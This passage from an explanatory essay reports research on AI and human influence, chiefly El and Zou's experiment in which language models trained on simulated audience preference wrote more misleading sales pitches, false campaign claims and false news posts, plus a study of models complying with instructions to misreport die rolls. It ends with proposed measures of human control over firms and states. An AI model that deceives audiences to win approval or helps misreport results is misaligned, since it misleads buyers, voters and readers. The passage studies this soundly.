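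The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. An employer who wants to cheat would be unlikely to add such a ban, so developers would have to build in the refusal or another party would have to impose it.

People may also resist handing over the work. In both tasks, 74 percent of the people who had given instructions said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But workers can't choose to do a task themselves if their employer has already automated it.

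### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a small version of the selection pressure that Alexander described. They had two language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real electronic products, statements for real election candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred.

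The researchers then trained the model on only the winning versions. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version. The models' instructions told them to stay truthful. Another AI system checked the messages for false claims and other problems.

The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

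| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| False campaign claims | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| False claims in news posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

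The increases look larger in relative terms. False claims in Qwen's news posts rose by 189 percent but still appeared in fewer than one post in 20. El and Zou's abstract also reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the larger gain in sales, misleading claims rose by only 5.7 percent.

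The models also probably did not win mainly by misleading people. After text-feedback training, Llama would win about 559 of 1,000 sales contests against its original version, 59 more than an even split. About 26 of its 1,000 pitches would be misleading, compared with 23 before. Even if all 26 misleading pitches won only because they misled customers, they would account for fewer than half of the 59 extra wins.

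A firm could therefore remove the flagged pitches and keep much of its advantage. But some of the remaining pitches may have won through exaggeration that the checking system did not flag, such as vague praise for "high-quality materials".

El and Zou compared the trained models with each other and with the originals, so it is unclear how much of the change came from competition and how much from further training of any kind. Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by more than half under the simpler method, but it gained almost no sales. If a model trained on randomly chosen pitches changed just as much, competition would not be the cause.

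The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. The main experiment used short biographies. When they used age, income and similar facts instead, misleading sales claims and populist language still rose by nearly a fifth on average. False campaign claims did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people gave the sales result some support, preferring the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Actual buyers can return a watch case or warn others about the seller, and El and Zou accept that this might discourage false claims. That protection would be weaker in markets like nursing care, where customers struggle to judge quality.

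Only the model's output changed in these simulations, so they provide no evidence that people came to want or do anything different. They do show how a firm's messages could become less honest without any employee deciding to lie. A human copywriter might refuse to make a false claim about a product's material, but a firm that trained its model on sales alone would have nobody in a position to refuse.

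Developers can still impose limits. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Measuring human influence over firms and states

Measuring how much influence people have over institutions requires more than data on how AI affects its users. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. They would track labour's share of GDP, the share of GDP produced by AI, the share of popular content that people create, the complexity of new laws, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They would also examine whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

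AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate while people and AI systems work together. Suppose a loan seller can make 10 loans a day alone, an AI system can make 15 alone, and the two can make 30 together. Without the AI system, the firm would lose two-thirds of its loans, and without the seller it would lose half. These shares add up to more than the whole, so statisticians would have to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

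Neither share would show who makes the decisions. The seller's wage counts towards labour's share even if she only reads out what the AI system writes. If she sets the rules for who may borrow, she may have a lot of influence even when the AI system does nearly all the work. Kulveit and colleagues also want a measure of human control over economic decisions, which would be closer to what matters but harder to define.

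The other proxies have similar weaknesses. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI might help citizens understand them. If a government made simpler laws a target, officials could shorten statutes and move the difficult parts into regulations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 to express the idea of effective human influence, but gives no measurements. A low score would not by itself mean permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain influence. The score also would not show how influence is distributed, so a country could score well while a few owners made most of the decisions and the loan seller made none.
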